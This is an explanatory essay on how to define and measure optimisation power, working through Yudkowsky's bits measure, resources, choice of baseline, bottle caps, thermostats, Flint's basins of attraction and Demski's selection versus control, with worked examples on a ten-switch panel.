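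On the panel with the lamp, though, exhaustive search is the best possible method. With ten switches it takes about 512 tries, or 0.02 bits per try. With twenty it takes about 524,000, or 0.00004 bits per try. The same program therefore looks 500 times less intelligent on the larger panel. The ratio can also favour stopping early. In best-of-n, each doubling of the draws adds only about one bit, so bits per draw are highest when the optimiser stops after one draw.

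A commenter called Nominull objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses power, while his intelligence depends on what he does with the resources he has left. If he could still shape the world as he wanted, he would have to be very intelligent. Suppose a person who can reach all ten switches can guarantee 10 bits, and can guarantee 5 bits after losing the use of an arm that reached half of them. The ratio of power to resources stays the same, at one bit per reachable switch. The ratio works less well for an AI that another commenter imagined, which has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything outside itself. However well it thinks, its optimisation power is zero, and so is the ratio.

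Robin Hanson asked what distinguished the measure from **wealth** and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky's definition divides optimisation power by the resources used, including money. A millionaire who pays engineers to build a car may get the same result as an inventor working with scrap, but spends far more. Money the millionaire leaves in the bank doesn't count. Another commenter saw wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since anyone who buys an iPhone is paying for the work of clever engineers.

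Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, ran into the same problem after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel attributes such power mostly to the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Intelligence doesn't always bring such power; Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Dividing by resources would correct for Stalin's power only if his authority could be counted as a resource, which is difficult because giving an order doesn't use up authority the way buying something uses up money.

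### What is a resource, and in what units?

A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* proposed that something is a resource if it could serve several goals and spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. Money, fuel and computing time pass this test. But another of Yudkowsky's readers had imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and so becomes far more powerful than Einstein. The password is the only thing he has that Einstein lacks, and although the money passes the test, the password fails because it still works after he has used it.

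The same comment pointed out that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. You save resources on one task so that you can spend them on something else you want, so if the task is everything you want, you have no reason to save them.

Even when the resources are known, they have no common unit. Processor time and memory are at least fungible, in that one unit of either is as good as another, but Yudkowsky asked how one would count the resources behind an essay that draws on a thousand separate memories. Economists compare unlike things by their market prices, but this works only if somebody has valued them sensibly, and prices can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because the economy sets them. One could instead look at how a mind trades its own resources against each other. If it would give up one unit of memory for two units of processor time,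 memory may be worth twice as much, or the mind may be half as good at using its processor.

Hanson thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He suggested using a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on each input. This would at least record the whole curve. For best-of-n, it would show that each additional bit requires doubling n, whether it is the fifth bit or the fortieth, and a cleverer search method would have a higher curve. Yudkowsky doubted that this would help with a system whose goals and internal workings are unknown, because one would first have to decide what its inputs and tasks were.

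But he conceded that his own formula was "handwaving", and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Random guessing would take about a trillion guesses to get 40 bits, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be no better than chance. Getting 80 bits that way would take about 10²⁴ guesses, some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used.

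Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs would then have no ranking. For example, if one program solves a problem in an hour with 16 gigabytes of memory and another takes two hours with 8, neither is clearly more efficient. A commenter added that results at a single level of resources are weak evidence of what a mind could do with more or less, and suggested that the ability to use extra resources might be part of intelligence.

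Using time alone as the divisor doesn't work either. Richard Kennaway, commenting on a post by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power*, suggested bits per second but noted that the score would be proportional to processor speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster doesn't make it intelligent.

Perrier uses energy as the common unit. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, and the system's performance on each is scored from 0 to 1. Intelligence, I, is the weighted total of these scores. The proposed measure is Φ = P/I, where P is the system's power consumption in watts, so lower values are better.

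Perrier then derives a minimum for Φ from Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_B T ln 2 joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The result is Φ ≥ (k_B T ln 2) F/(ατ), where F is the factor by which the hardware's energy use exceeds the theoretical minimum, α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield, and τ is the running time. A system can therefore improve by wasting less energy or by getting more intelligence out of each operation.

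Any computer or brain uses energy, so the unit applies widely. But the bound assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far this holds. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their weights, and two systems that use the same amount of energy may need very different amounts of data or time.

### A program or a whole system?

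In Perrier's example, the same neural network gets a different score on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a brain-inspired chip, so the score applies to the program and hardware together. In May 2012, readers of Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power* argued about whether Yudkowsky's measure works the same way.

Armstrong also objected in his post that the measure records how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He argued that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reader replied that the problem itself could explain the small improvement. For example, if solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99, a single bit secures 0.99 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

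The argument about resources began when a commenter complained that the measure gives the highest score to exhaustive search, a "brain-dead" algorithm. Another participant replied that the measure already accounts for resources because it scores the outcome achieved. An AI scores zero if it has too little memory to finish its calculations, or if it is still working through the possibilities when somebody smashes it a year later. The critic conceded that this largely answered the objection, but added that the resource limits have to be specified somewhere, because exhaustive search scores differently with ten minutes than with ten years. On the 40-switch panel with the lamp, a machine that tries a million settings a second would almost certainly score 0 bits in ten minutes, but would be certain to score 40 bits within two weeks.

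The defender answered that the score belongs to a particular system, made up of the agent, its code, its hardware and the power available to it. The definition fails only for someone who wants to measure the optimisation power of an algorithm in the abstract.

Tying the score to a system makes it well defined, but a clever program on a slow machine can then score the same as a crude program on a fast one. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* separated these cases by distinguishing power from effort. Power can be observed from outside, regardless of how a mind searches. Effort, which the commenter noted people sometimes call "optimization pressure", depends on the search method and is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the work each one takes. The earlier suggestion instead used "pressure" for the total bits exerted. For the 40-switch panel with the lamp, pressure is 40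 bits in the earlier sense and 550 billion tries in the sense of effort.

Attaching the score to a system also requires deciding what the system includes. A reader of *Optimization* had already asked whether a computer's energy reserves are part of the optimiser. The reader imagined two identical machines locked underground on the moon, only one of which has enough energy to get out.

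## Where the optimiser ends and its constraints begin

A score in bits compares what happened with what would have happened without the optimiser. This baseline excludes anything counted as part of the optimiser and includes anything counted as part of its circumstances. Reclassifying an energy supply or a rule can therefore change the score without changing the result.

### A rule against the best outcomes

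Suppose the panel's owner forbids turning on any of the last four switches while the first six are all on. This rules out the 15 best settings. An agent then finds the best remaining setting, ranked 16th, which has the first six switches on and the last four off.

Of the 1,024 settings, 16 are at least as good as the one the agent reached, so its score is log₂(1,024/16) = 6 bits. But the rule permits only 1,009 settings, and the agent reached the best of them. Counting only those, its score is log₂ 1,009, or about 9.98 bits. That is almost the 10 bits an unconstrained agent would score by turning on every switch.

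For any rule, the probability of doing at least this well splits into two parts:

P(at least as good) = P(permitted) × P(at least as good, given permitted) + P(barred and at least as good).

In this example, the share of settings at least as good as the agent's choice is 16/1,024 = (1,009/1,024 × 1/1,009) + 15/1,024. The second term limits the first score to 6 bits, because 15 of the 16 settings that count as "at least this good" are ones the agent wasn't allowed to choose.

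Now add a weaker agent, which always ends up with the sixteenth-best setting available to it.

| Agent | Rule | Rank reached | Bits, all 1,024 settings | Bits, available settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Stronger | Best 15 barred | 16 | 6 | 9.98 |
| Weaker | None | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Weaker | Best 15 barred | 31 | 5.05 | 5.98 |

The stronger agent under the rule and the weaker agent without it both reach rank 16, and both score 6 bits against the full space. This score measures the result, so it is the one to use for judging how good the panel's setting is or how far someone has moved it. Adding or removing the rule hardly changes an agent's score against the available settings. That score measures how well the agent selects among its options, so it is more useful for predicting what the agent would do if the owner dropped the rule, which matters when deciding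 how far to trust a restriction. The prediction assumes that the agent would search the barred settings as well as the others. An agent that had memorised the setting at rank 16 would also score 9.98 bits under the rule, but might do no better without it.

Adding a fixed number of bits to every agent's result would not correct for the rule. The rule lowers the stronger agent's result by 4 bits but the weaker agent's by only 0.95, because the weaker agent would not have reached most of the barred settings anyway.

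Constraints can also raise the score measured against the full space. If the first switch is locked on, the worst 512 settings are impossible. An agent that turns on the rest still scores 10 bits against all 1,024 settings, but one of those bits comes from the lock, so the agent scores only 9 against the 512 available settings.

A third way to treat a rule is to include it in the ranking. If the agent prefers every permitted setting to any barred one, the 15 barred settings belong at the bottom of its preference ordering. The setting it chose then ranks first out of 1,024, and the agent scores the full 10 bits. Yudkowsky's measure uses the optimiser's own preferences, so this treatment is right for an agent that cares about the rule itself, but not for one that obeys only because the owner is watching.

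### The moon, the island and the taco

Will Pearson, a reader of *Optimization*, asked whether the moon computers' energy is part of the optimiser. He also asked how much of the universe a process would have to include before its power had a unique value.

Counting only the available outcomes worked for the panel, but it doesn't help here. The computer without energy has only one available outcome, staying where it is, so it has nothing to select from and scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits however good its software is. To discover that the two machines are equally capable, you would have to inspect them or give the second as much energy as the first.

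If the energy belongs to the optimiser, the two machines are different optimisers, and their different scores are unsurprising. If it belongs to the circumstances, they are the same optimiser in two situations, and the software has no single score. Another reader told Pearson that they would judge optimisation by its results, and that how to measure efficiency depends on what one is asking. They had read that Neanderthals, despite their larger brain cavities, may have died out because our ancestors bred faster, which raises the question of which species had the better optimisation process.

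If we remove the computer and the energy in turn to see how much each contributes, each seems responsible for the whole escape, because the escape fails without it. A commenter on *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches*, a post about counterfactuals, accepted this, giving the example of a ten-link chain in which each link is 100 per cent responsible for the chain holding together, which makes 1,000 per cent in total. The same method can also give no credit to anyone. If two people are both about to turn on every switch of the panel, removing either one changes nothing, so each scores 0 bits for a result worth 10.

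Pearson's other example was that he could build a far better vehicle in a workshop than on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew, even if much of the extra effort comes at the end. On this view, the bits in Pearson's vehicle belong to a process that includes whoever made the tools and the junkyard parts.

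To measure Pearson's own contribution, we have to use a baseline that keeps the workshop and puts somebody else in it. Suppose one person in 16 could build an equally good motor vehicle there, while one castaway in 1,024 could make a wooden bicycle as good as Pearson's. Pearson then gets 4 bits for the motor vehicle and 10 for the bicycle. Against a random arrangement of atoms, the motor vehicle would score higher than the bicycle, because it is the better vehicle and fewer arrangements match it.

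A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but Yudkowsky's measure gives vastly more bits to the first. The commenter also compares having a taco in Berkeley with having one in a desert. This raises the same problem, because both outcomes score the same if every possible state of the world counts equally.

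The commenter considered making the baseline depend on the place. If someone with no particular plan would end the day with a taco one time in four in Berkeley and one time in 1,024 in the desert, then getting a taco is worth 2 bits in Berkeley and 10 in the desert, which seems fairer. But a day without a taco scores 0 bits in either place, so a person who succeeds every day in Berkeley and one day in ten in the desert still looks weaker in the desert, averaging 1 bit a day there and 2 in Berkeley.

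### What if you knew everything?

Garrett Baker, who worried that understanding an optimiser makes its results less surprising, added in the same comments that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. *Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* makes a similar argument. Many people would call Elon Musk a powerful optimiser, but a sufficiently good predictor would not have been surprised when Tesla and SpaceX succeeded. The post also asks what would have happened without today's storm in Texas. An ancient Greek can easily imagine a calmer Zeus. A weather expert, who saw the storm coming three days ago, would also have to imagine different recent weather in the neighbouring states, and a superintelligence might find no way for the storm not to have happened.

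Alex Altair, a researcher who has been trying to formalise optimisation, replied that the surprise is conditional on there being no optimiser, so even someone who foresaw everything Musk did could find SpaceX very improbable in a world without him. Baker had also complained that a definition based on predictions would be like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair distinguished defining optimisation, as a system's state moving up an ordering, from measuring it. Yudkowsky's bits measure how much of that movement has happened, as length measures an object without defining it.

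In another commenter's example, you build a robot to tidy a room that you think would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits. Learning more about the room can raise or lower the score. If you become surer that nobody else would have tidied up, and the chance falls to one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits. If you learn that a cleaner was due that afternoon, the score drops almost to zero.

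Altair's reply answers the objection where it concerns knowledge of the optimiser, but complete knowledge of the baseline is a real problem. The commenter who gave the robot example noted that probabilities of 0 have to be avoided. Someone who knew exactly how the room would have turned out without the robot would give every outcome a probability of 0 or 1, so the robot would score either infinity or zero. Likewise, if you knew that the coins would have left the panel at rank 700, every better setting would score infinitely many bits and every other setting none. The measure can give intermediate values only if the baseline covers a range of possible outcomes.

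One way to get such a range is by repetition. For anyone who dislikes imaginary worlds, the robot's defender suggested a controlled experiment in which the experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up again and records what happens without it. Repeating the second part many times would give a frequency instead of a belief, but it would be slow. If the room ends up tidy without the robot once in 2,048 trials, measuring that rate takes many thousands of trials, and a 40-bit result would need more than a trillion. The experimenter would also have to decide what counts as the same room, including whether the cleaner still comes.

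The commenter who raised the taco example pressed this point in response to Altair's reply, asking how we know that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert, or that grabbing a bottle is more likely when there is one on the table. In their view, "figuring out the 'default' distribution is the entire problem", because a good account of which outcomes are likely by default would already contain most of what we wanted to know about which tasks are hard.

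Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) largely accepts that the baseline is a choice. Its example is a rocket carrying samples from another planet back to Earth. The baseline could treat every point in the volume of space containing both planets as equally likely, or it could include only outcomes that release the energy in the fuel, or only orbits with that energy that pass through the launch site. If the rocket has enough fuel to reach only a millionth of the volume, and the target on Earth lies within that part, counting only the reachable part lowers the score by about 20 bits. The draft concludes that the more you assume you know about the system, the less surprising a successful landing will be.

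That seems right, and it means a measurement in bits is incomplete without its baseline. The measurement still isn't arbitrary, because once someone has specified what the room would be like without the robot, whether the robot does better than that is a matter of fact.

### Forgetting the agent and nothing else

In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Abram Demski explains why specifying the baseline is harder than it looks. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can predict that you will arrive, though not which turns your friend will take. To measure the friend's optimisation power, you imagine the car turning at random at each junction and ask how likely it would be to arrive as quickly. If there are ten junctions with three ways out of each, and only one route is fast, arriving that quickly amounts to nearly 16 bits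 of optimisation power.

Those random turns differ from what you expect, because if you thought the car might turn left at the next junction, you would also expect the friend to correct for it and still get you to the airport. The baseline has to leave out the driver's goal of reaching the airport while keeping the streets, the traffic and a moving car. Demski thinks people can do this in many cases, but he suspects that a general procedure would need an "agency detector" to mark out the agent before removing it. The measure could then be used to check agents that had already been found, but not to find them.

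The score also depends on how much of the optimiser you remove. If you delete the friend who is driving you but leave the car moving, it will crash. If you replace your friend with a local taxi driver, you will almost certainly arrive on time, so your friend's score falls to nearly 0 bits.

An early critic of Yudkowsky's measure noticed a related difficulty with comparing outcomes. A full description of the world after an optimiser has acted includes the optimiser, so it can't match any outcome from a world where the optimiser never existed. To compare the panel's setting across two such worlds, you have to ignore the person standing beside it. This is easy with a panel, but much harder when the optimiser has altered most of its surroundings.

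Altair's *Draft the optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes locating an optimiser by changing one part of a system at a time and running it again. The test case is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving shapes. If flipping certain cells stops the gun, the optimiser is located in those cells. Some optimisers have no such location. Evolution is spread across the whole planet, since life would eventually refill any square mile of the Earth's surface that was destroyed.

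However, the test would not settle Pearson's question of whether energy is part of the optimiser or a precondition for its success. Removing the moon computer's energy stops the escape, which suggests that the energy is part of the optimiser. But Altair points out that some changes to an empty region of the grid would create a pattern that flies into the glider gun and destroys it. He would call the region's emptiness a precondition for the gun's success, but he would not call the region part of the gun.

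Demski's own proposal uses Alice's beliefs as the baseline, instead of an imaginary world without Bob. Alice "endorses" Bob's choice if learning what he chose would lead her to choose the same thing herself. In symbols, C(P(· | Bob chose a), U) = a, where P is Alice's beliefs, U is a goal and C is the choice she would make given those beliefs and that goal. If this holds, Alice sees Bob as optimising for U.

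Endorsement gives a yes or a no instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to recover degrees by comparing agents. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would still follow Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but would not still follow Bob after hearing Carol's. A commenter showed that this doesn't always produce a consistent ranking. Suppose the goal is to guess the result of a hidden coin flip. Bob and Carol both peek, but Bob is wrong one time in four and Carol one time in a hundred. Dave plays 1 when Carol is wrong and 0 otherwise. Alice follows Bob over Dave, from whose choice alone she learns nothing about the coin, and she follows Carol over Bob. But she can't always follow Carol after hearing Dave's choice, because one time in a hundred he plays 1 and she learns that Carol is wrong.

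Another commenter asked whether Alice could recognise only agents at least as good as herself, since a strong chess player wouldn't copy a weak player's moves. Demski answered a similar worry about children by proposing to judge them from a more limited point of view, with less time or information. Alice's choice also depends on which options she considers. If she knows the ranking and considers only the 1,009 permitted settings, she will endorse the agent that chose rank 16, but if she considers all 1,024, she will turn on every switch and conclude that the agent wasn't optimising.

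### Four ways to set the baseline

The simplest baseline is a **uniform count**, which treats every outcome as equally likely. It holds the list of outcomes fixed and ignores how they come about, so two people who agree on the list will always get the same score. However, the score depends on which outcomes are listed. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested adding a huge number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break in various ways, all ranked below the outcome in which they hold. Anything would then look like a very strong optimiser, merely because the laws of physics held. The same problem arises on a smaller scale if we add ten switches to the panel that are glued on, and rank every combination with a glued switch off below all the others. A count of all 2²⁰ combinations now gives every achievable setting 10 extra bits.

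The commenter concluded that some counterfactual baseline is unavoidable. Anyone who tries to do without one will end up with something equivalent to a particular baseline while pretending it is objective.

Another candidate is what would happen if the agent did nothing (a **null action**). This keeps the agent's surroundings, body and resources the same and changes only what it does. An agent gets no credit for what a timer would have done anyway, but it does get credit for keeping the panel at rank 1 against interference. One commenter liked that this approach would give more credit to someone who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 than to someone who had $1,000,000 all along and did nothing.

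Doing nothing is not always a well-defined option, though. A driver on a motorway could "do nothing" by holding the wheel steady or by letting go of it, and if letting go is the baseline, merely staying on the road counts as a lot of optimisation. One also has to decide whether a constraint still applies when the agent is idle. On the panel with 15 barred settings, suppose fair coins set the switches whenever the agent does nothing. If the rule applies only to people, the coins can land on a barred setting, and rank 16 scores 6 bits. If the owner tosses the coins again whenever they land on a barred setting, rank 16 scores 9.98 bits.

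A **reference agent** is another agent put in the optimiser's place, in the same surroundings. Bagiński calls it a "measuring stick" in *some problems with ordinal optimization frame*. To use it, one works out the probabilities of the states it would reach at each moment, then scores other agents against those probabilities. The null action is the special case in which the reference agent never does anything. A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* said that they do something similar when admiring a competent friend, by imagining what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do this but doubted that it could be made into satisfying mathematics, at least without an agent detector.

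This is the most natural way to hold constraints fixed, since both agents face the same rules and have the same tools. It requires a clear division between agent and environment, which a chess player has but evolution arguably doesn't. The choice of reference also matters a lot. Yudkowsky noted in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people tend to assume human-level ability when judging AI, so they give little credit to solutions that are obvious to a human, even if a chimpanzee could never find them. In 2008 he thought this was one reason people said there had been no progress in AI.

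Bagiński adds that when to make the comparison is another free choice. Suppose an agent reaches rank 16 within a minute under the rule and leaves the panel there. The reference agent tries one random permitted setting a minute and keeps the best it has found. After one minute the agent's score is 9.98 bits. After an hour the reference agent has about a 6 per cent chance of having found the same setting, and the score falls to 4.1 bits. After a day it is 0.4 bits. The agent's result hasn't changed, but its score falls because the reference agent has had longer to search.

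Altair's **counterfactual optimisation**, from the *Toolbox* draft, is a system's gain in bits minus the average gain over the same length of time across a set of starting conditions. Nobody has to delete the optimiser, because the average includes it. If an optimiser gains 8 bits but appears in only one starting condition in 1,000, and nothing else gains anything, it raises the average by just 0.008 bits. If it appears in half of them, the average is 4 bits and its score drops to 4. The score therefore depends on the set of starting conditions, which somebody still has to choose.

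Averaging over different starts can also credit the wrong thing. Suppose a timer turns on the panel's first switch every evening, which gains about 1 bit on average over all 1,024 starting settings. One evening the panel starts with the first four switches on, worth 4 bits, and somebody turns on the next two, bringing it to 6. Subtracting the timer's average from this 2-bit gain leaves a counterfactual score of about 1. But the first switch was already on, so the person produced the whole gain and the timer contributed nothing. On another evening only the second, third and fourth switches are on, worth 0.83 bits, and nobody comes. The timer turns on the first switch, which brings the panel to 4 bits. After subtracting the average, this scores about 2.2 bits, although only the timer acted, as it does every evening.

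Bagiński points out that agents that start from the same state and run for the same time have the same average, so subtracting it can't change which agent comes out ahead. Similarly, changing the baseline can create or remove ties between single outcomes but can't reverse their order. Under any baseline, a result at least as good as the better outcome is no more likely than a result at least as good as the worse one.

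Averages over uncertain outcomes are less stable. Suppose one agent reaches rank 1 half the time and the worst setting the other half, while another always reaches rank 64. Measured against a baseline of fair coins, they average 5 and 4 bits. Now suppose that, without either agent, a timer would turn on every switch on half of all evenings and coins would set the switches on the other evenings. Reaching rank 1 is then worth only about 1 bit, so the first agent averages 0.5 bits and the second 0.91. The second agent now has the higher average, although both behave exactly as before.

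## Constraints that look like optimisers

A screw cap keeps water in a bottle. Without it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. Suppose only one uncapped bottle in 1,024 would still be full after a year. If fuller bottles rank higher, a capped bottle that is still full scores 10 bits, the same as someone who turns on all ten switches on the panel. Yet the cap seems to be a constraint on the water rather than an optimiser.

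Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) uses this example, which came from Demski, against a family of definitions in which Filan includes Yudkowsky's. They count a system as optimising an objective to the extent that the objective ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Because optimisation power doesn't depend on how a result comes about, a cap that can only sit there scores as highly as an agent that gets the same result by comparing its options and picking the best.

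Filan's practical concern was that someone might train a neural network to control a machine without realising that the network had itself begun to search for actions that score well on some metric, and that this search might lead to unwelcome outcomes. Ideally, one could find the search by inspecting the code before running it. A definition based on results requires running the system first, and it also counts bottle caps as optimisers.

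Yudkowsky's reply is the same as for a coin that always lands heads. Describing the cap as "a rigid object of a certain shape" predicts its behaviour more briefly than any goal does, so there is no reason to attribute a goal to it. Filan accepted that this excludes the cap but was uneasy, because a program that optimises badly, in complicated ways that its source code fully predicts, should surely still count as an optimiser. A liver is also much harder to describe than a cap. Without a liver, Filan would be dead and earn nothing, and with the rest of his body as it is, the liver could do little else to make him much richer. It still seems wrong to call the liver an optimiser of Filan's bank balance.

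Comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the optimiser can also miss real optimisers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a kind of thought experiment from moral philosophy, in which a person does something deliberately but would have ended up doing it anyway. Similarly, someone who works out the best setting of the panel can score 0 bits if a timer would have turned on every switch anyway.

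### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint looks at how a whole system responds to disturbance. An optimising system tends to move from any state in a large set, the **basin of attraction**, towards a smaller **target set**, even after a disturbance. Its **robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and how severe they can be, while it still heads for the target.

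The program that computes the square root of two is an example, because it still converges on the right answer if you overwrite its current guess while it is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you overwrote a variable they were using. The basin is a wide range of positive guesses, and the target is a single number. However, the program is not robust to changes in its code.

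| System | Basin | Target set | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | Rolls back down |
| Room with a thermostat | Temperatures the heating can correct | Temperatures near the setting | Returns to the setting |
| Tree in fertile soil | A living tree of any size, or a seed | A tree at its full size | Regrows, even from a stump |
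| Capped bottle | Water inside | Water inside | Spilt water stays out |

The capped bottle does not qualify as an optimiser because its target set is no smaller than its basin. We can express this in bits by measuring how far a system narrows its possible starting states. A person who always returns the panel to all ten switches on narrows 1,024 starting states to one, which is 10 bits. If glue holds all ten switches on, the panel has only one possible starting state, so the narrowing is 0 bits. The glue and the cap therefore score 0 bits by this measure, although the same results scored 10 bits against a baseline without them.

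A reader of Flint's essay objected that drawing the cap's basin so tightly is arbitrary. One could include states in which some of the water is outside the bottle. An ordinary cap would still fail, because that water has no tendency to go back in. But if a special cap let water molecules in and never out, a bottle in a sealed room would eventually collect all the water, and the system would pass. Whether or not thermodynamics permits such a cap, the example suggests that the system's behaviour matters more than where one draws the basin.

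However, the size of the narrowing depends on how the system is described. Another reader pointed out that you can add any number of dummy variables that the system resets to zero at every step. The basin then grows without limit while the target set stays the same size. Switches glued to the panel caused the same problem for a uniform baseline.

### Which part does the optimising?

Some optimising systems, which Flint calls dualistic, divide into an engine and an object. For example, if a robot is moving a vase and you push the vase around, the robot will adapt, but a tiny change to the robot's memory may stop it working or change where it puts the vase. Where a system's states have locations, Dovetail's *Optimization* page uses "optimiser" for the region you can attribute the optimisation to.

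A tree has no such region. Its DNA is a poor candidate for the engine, because every cell has a copy, so damaging a few copies hardly affects the tree's growth, and DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery. Natural selection produced the tree's ancestors, but it doesn't make this tree grow from a seed.

Flint treats the liver similarly. A person earning money and the economy together form an optimising system, and that system needs the person's liver. Asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Flint would therefore ask only which whole systems optimise, rather than which things are optimisers.

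That resolves the problem of the liver, but if you can't say which part of a system is the optimiser, you can't say how much of a result is due to the optimiser and how much to its constraints. A ball in a valley, for example, is an optimising system made up only of gravity, friction and the shape of the ground, all of which are constraints on the ball.

### Putting a number on robustness

Flint describes robustness in terms of dimensions, the separate ways a system can vary. Adding a robot that moves the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system robust in new dimensions, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing one bit of its code might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. We can't tell whether the system has become more robust overall just by counting dimensions.

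Altair has suggested measuring how many bits of optimisation survive a disturbance. Altair also proposed flipping cells in the Game of Life to locate an optimiser, and counting the gliders lost after each flip would show how robust a glider gun is. Altair expects most flips either to ruin the gun or to make no difference. For quantities that vary continuously, you could calculate how quickly the score falls as each one changes. But a change in a particle's position and a change in its momentum have different units, so it isn't clear how to compare them. Altair therefore leans towards averaging the score over a probability distribution of the disturbances that might happen.

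Suppose someone forces off one randomly chosen switch on the panel. An attendant turns it back on, and the panel returns to 10 bits. If glue was holding the switches instead, the forced switch stays off. Losing the last switch leaves the panel at rank 2, worth 9 bits, while losing the first leaves it at rank 513, worth just under 1 bit. The average over all ten switches is about 5.3 bits. The glue and the attendant score the same before the disturbance, but afterwards the attendant scores about 4.7 bits higher on average. The gap would shrink or reverse if the likely disturbances included the attendant falling asleep.

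A robust process can also achieve a less improbable result than a fragile one. Altair's *Introduction to optimization* compares its sample-carrying rocket with space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater. The probes reach the bottom almost regardless of what is inside them. The rocket needs its parts arranged in a very particular way even to leave the ground, but it achieves a far less likely result.

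### A thermostat that responds and one that is frozen

Bottles survive many disturbances, such as a knock that makes the water slosh against the cap. The cap blocks the water without changing its behaviour, whereas a thermostat changes what it does when the temperature changes. J Bostock's measure, summarised in *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information* (2023), builds on this difference.

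Choose a candidate optimiser A, an earlier variable n to disturb and a later variable m to observe. Change n very slightly and see how much m changes. Then repeat the calculation with A frozen, which means that A does exactly what it would have done without the disturbance. The measure is

Op(A; n, m) = −log |(∂m/∂n with A responding) / (∂m/∂n with A frozen)|.

Suppose a well-insulated room is at its set temperature, and a draught cools it by 1 °C. Each minute, the thermostat makes the heating close half of the remaining gap, so after three minutes the gap is 1/8 °C. If the thermostat were frozen, the heating would carry on as though there had been no draught, and the gap would still be 1 °C. The ratio of the two gaps is 1/8, so the thermostat scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it closed three quarters of the gap each minute, 1/64 °C would remain after three minutes, and it would score 6 bits.

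Now suppose the walls let in warmth from next door, which is also at 20 °C, and this alone would close half the gap each minute. The thermostat halves whatever gap is left, so together they close three quarters of it each minute. After three minutes the gap is 1/64 °C with the thermostat responding and 1/8 °C with it frozen. The ratio is again 1/8, so the thermostat still scores 3 bits, which excludes the walls' effect.

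A rigid bottle cap scores zero because it wasn't going to respond, so freezing it changes nothing. As Bostock notes, the two derivatives are equal whenever A doesn't depend on n. This requires describing the cap by its position. The force it exerts on the water changes when the bottle is tipped, so freezing that force instead would let water through.

Freezing A removes the need to imagine a world without it, but substitutes are still a problem. If a standby thermostat takes over the moment the main one fails to respond, the gap closes equally fast whether or not the main one is frozen, so the main thermostat scores zero. The measure also doesn't settle what the liver is optimising. A liver that clears a toxin from the blood protects its owner's health and therefore their earnings, so it would score well for both.

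The measure also depends on an optimiser's resources. Bostock tried a thermostat with limited power. When the room is far from the set temperature, the heating runs at full power with or without a small disturbance, so the thermostat scores zero. To fix this, Bostock added up the share of a small difference that the thermostat removes at each starting temperature from 5 to 45 degrees, with the target at 25. When the system could change the temperature by one degree per unit of time, the total after ten units was just under 20 degrees, meaning that starting temperatures spread over 40 degrees ended up spread over about 20. Halving the power halved the total, although the thermostat followed the same rule. The measure therefore distinguishes a thermostat from a bottle cap without separating the effect of the thermostat's rule from that of the boiler's power.

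A system can converge on a target even while one of its parts works against that convergence. Bostock applied the measure to the Lorenz system, three equations that model convection in simplified form, with settings that make all three variables settle at zero. The first variable had a negative score for its effect on the other two, meaning that its response amplified disturbances to them. The whole system meets Flint's definition, but the first variable isn't the optimiser.

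### Selection and control

Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), argues that "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. A **selection** process, such as best-of-n, tries out options, finds out how good each one is and outputs one. Trying an option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A **control** process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single run. It receives partial information along the way, and each move affects which moves are possible later. Demski contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport you to any point in space and back until you found the target.

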